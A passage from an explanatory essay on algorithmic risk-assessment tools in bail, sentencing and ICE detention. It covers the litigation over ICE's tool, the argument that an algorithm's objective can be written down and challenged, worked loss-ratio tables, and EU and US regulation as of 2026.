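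The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) and the Bronx Defenders, a public defense office, sued ICE in 2020. Federal law requires ICE to decide individually whether to hold each person, and they argued that it was locking up thousands automatically. The judge ordered ICE to comply while the case continued. In a motion that December, the NYCLU (2020) said that ICE's own witness had not identified any policy the agency had changed in response, and that officers were still using the 2017 version of the tool. The case ended in a settlement that guaranteed people a fair assessment for release, according to PoliticsNY's *Bronx Defenders Secure Settlement With ICE to End Its Secret Practice* (2022).

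Three years later, the lawyers returned to court. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025) relays their claim that ICE's New York office released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8%. If that is right, the successful challenge to the tool did not secure individual decisions for long. Outsiders have to keep checking what officers decide as well as what the tool can recommend.

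### The case for writing the objective down

There is a good argument that people can challenge an algorithm's aims more easily than a judge's. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019), which shares three authors with the New York bail study, makes this argument about discrimination. It distinguishes two algorithms, one that scores each person and one that learns from past data how to score. Somebody has to tell the learning algorithm what to predict, so there can be a record of the goal. No such record exists for a human decision-maker, who may lie about the reasons for a decision or not know them. An investigator can also change one fact about a defendant and run the algorithm again to see whether the score changes, which nobody can do with a judge.

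A written objective also makes conflicts between aims measurable. Suppose a college wants to admit more minority students, but doing so would lower average first-year grades because some applicants went to worse schools. An algorithm can show how much grades would fall, and the college then has to say whether it accepts that trade-off.

All this depends on rules that require someone to keep the training data and the other components and to let outsiders examine them. Without such rules, Kleinberg and colleagues warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. Loomis had no such access. In Pennsylvania, where the public could examine most of this material, people could argue about a single point for gender. The immigration case also supports the argument, because ICE's change to its software left evidence, while a quiet instruction to officers to be harsher might have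 been much harder to prove.

One objection is that people who aren't experts can't see the choices behind numbers. "One standard deviation above the mean" sounds like a technical detail, and few people would recognize it as a decision about how many offenders to label dangerous. A legislator voting on SB 10 would not have seen that the cutoffs might treat two ethnic groups differently. The objection is mostly to how officials publish their choices. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing could have written that 48 of every 100 people with its high-risk label would not reoffend, and anyone could have formed an opinion about that.

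The other objection is that legislators sometimes leave a law's aims vague on purpose. Those who disagree about the value of liberty can still agree on "reasonably assuring public safety" and leave judges to interpret it case by case. If they had to vote on a ratio, they might agree on nothing, or on a ratio harsher than judges' existing practice. A vague standard also lets judges account for unexpected circumstances, like those of the Houston defendant who missed court because he was in custody elsewhere.

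That defense of vague law is strong when judges decide without a score, but much weaker once a system sorts people into categories, because the cutoffs imply a ratio whether or not the statute mentions one. A vague statute then leaves the choice of ratio to a panel, a foundation or a company. Legislators who want to keep the ratio open could decline to order such a tool, or let the score determine only something minor, as it now does in Pennsylvania.

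Writing an aim down can also help legislators discover, before they vote, that it is impossible to meet. Solow-Niederman and colleagues describe a 2019 Idaho bill that defined a tool as free of bias if it predicted equally well for protected classes and everyone else, with balanced error rates. On some readings of that definition, no imperfect tool can satisfy both conditions when the groups reoffend at different rates.

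### Ways to test a choice of weights

Officials can publish a tool's results under several weightings of false positives against false negatives and let readers find the one closest to their own view. Pennsylvania's table has enough information to try this. The example here assumes that judges give longer sentences to everyone in the high-risk column and that this prevents all of their new offenses. Each missed reoffender counts as a loss of 1, and each needlessly lengthened sentence counts as a loss of *r*.

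| Value of *r* | Loss if nobody gets a longer sentence | Loss if the high-risk group does | Loss if everybody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15,454 | 4,604 | 3,040 |
| 0.5 | 15,454 | 8,991 | 15,199 |
| 1 | 15,454 | 14,474 | 30,398 |
| 2 | 15,454 | 25,441 | 60,796 |

Following the label is the best of the three policies only if *r* is between about 0.18 and 1.09. Someone who thinks a needlessly long sentence is twice as bad as a missed reoffender should therefore want judges to ignore the label, even though it predicts better than a coin flip. This calculation counts only mistakes as harms. If a longer sentence also harms people who would have reoffended, the upper limit falls to about 0.52. Holston and the commission could have agreed on every figure in the commission's table and still disagreed about the tool, because they may have had different values of *r* in mind.

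People can also infer how a court weighs liberty against crime from its past decisions. If a court releases people with a 25% risk and jails people with a 30% risk, its threshold is between the two. On the approach that counts only mistakes, the court is treating a needless detention as between one-third and three-sevenths as bad as a missed crime. People can then ask the court whether it stands by that weighting. For ICE's tool after June 2017, the same method puts the weight on liberty close to zero, because the tool didn't recommend release at any level of risk.

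Inferred ratios need care because they assume that judges' decisions follow risk. Rambachan and Ludwig found that, for at least a fifth of the New York judges they tested, no ratio could explain the judge's choices. If a judge releases single parents despite high scores, the method may overstate how much that judge dislikes jailing people in general. Even a ratio that courts have used for years may be a bad one.

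The public could also help to set the weights directly. Stevenson and Mayson's survey about jail and crime is a possible starting point, and a commission could hold hearings on the ratio between the weights. According to published accounts, Pennsylvania's hearings were about whether the tool was acceptable, and nobody seems to have asked the witnesses for a ratio. Some of them would surely have refused to trade a person's liberty against other people's safety at any ratio. A fair process would have to treat their refusal as a demand for a constraint rather than as a missing answer.

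Before anyone sets weights, it helps to know where people's interests conflict and who controls what. Faddoul and colleagues studied this for the PSA in San Francisco. They interviewed a deputy public defender, a computer scientist, an ACLU official and two people with past convictions, and asked the latter two to sort cards showing kinds of information by how well each would predict a defendant's behavior. In their comparison, a judge without the tool decides which facts matter, while a judge with it decides what to do with scores based on facts the designers chose. A defendant who thinks the tool uses the wrong facts therefore has a complaint against the foundation that designed it, which won't be in the courtroom.

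Five interviews are too few to establish what San Franciscans want, but they included people whom surveys of judges and lawyers leave out. The researchers also propose a redesigned tool that prints an error rate beside each prediction and makes no recommendation when that rate exceeds a threshold, which someone would still have to set.

### The law in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, comes close to requiring developers to write the objective down. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. It allows other systems but classes many as high-risk, including those that help judges interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and those that police use to assess the risk of reoffending. Software for routine office work in courts is not classed as high-risk.

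Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must document what the system is designed to optimize and which trade-offs were made. That document is for regulators, so a defendant may never see it. But someone seriously affected by a decision based on such a system can demand an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. As passed, the Act applied these duties from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027 at the latest.

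The United States has no comparable statute. Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk* (2020) observes that criminal justice, unlike other areas of law, lacks detailed regulations on what a risk assessment may contain and how experts and judges should review it. Some of the newest guidance comes from the Council on Criminal Justice, a policy organization whose task force published a framework in March 2026 for agencies considering buying or using AI.

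The Council on Criminal Justice's *Critical Case Studies* (2026) applies that framework to hypothetical uses of AI in police report writing, public defenders' work and the classification of people in state prisons, but not in bail or sentencing. The task force does not rate products, because the same technology can raise different questions depending on who uses it, for what purpose and on whom. That fits Pennsylvania's experience, where the commission made its scores easier to defend largely by changing their purpose. The framework is only advice, so a defendant can't appeal on the ground that a county ignored it.
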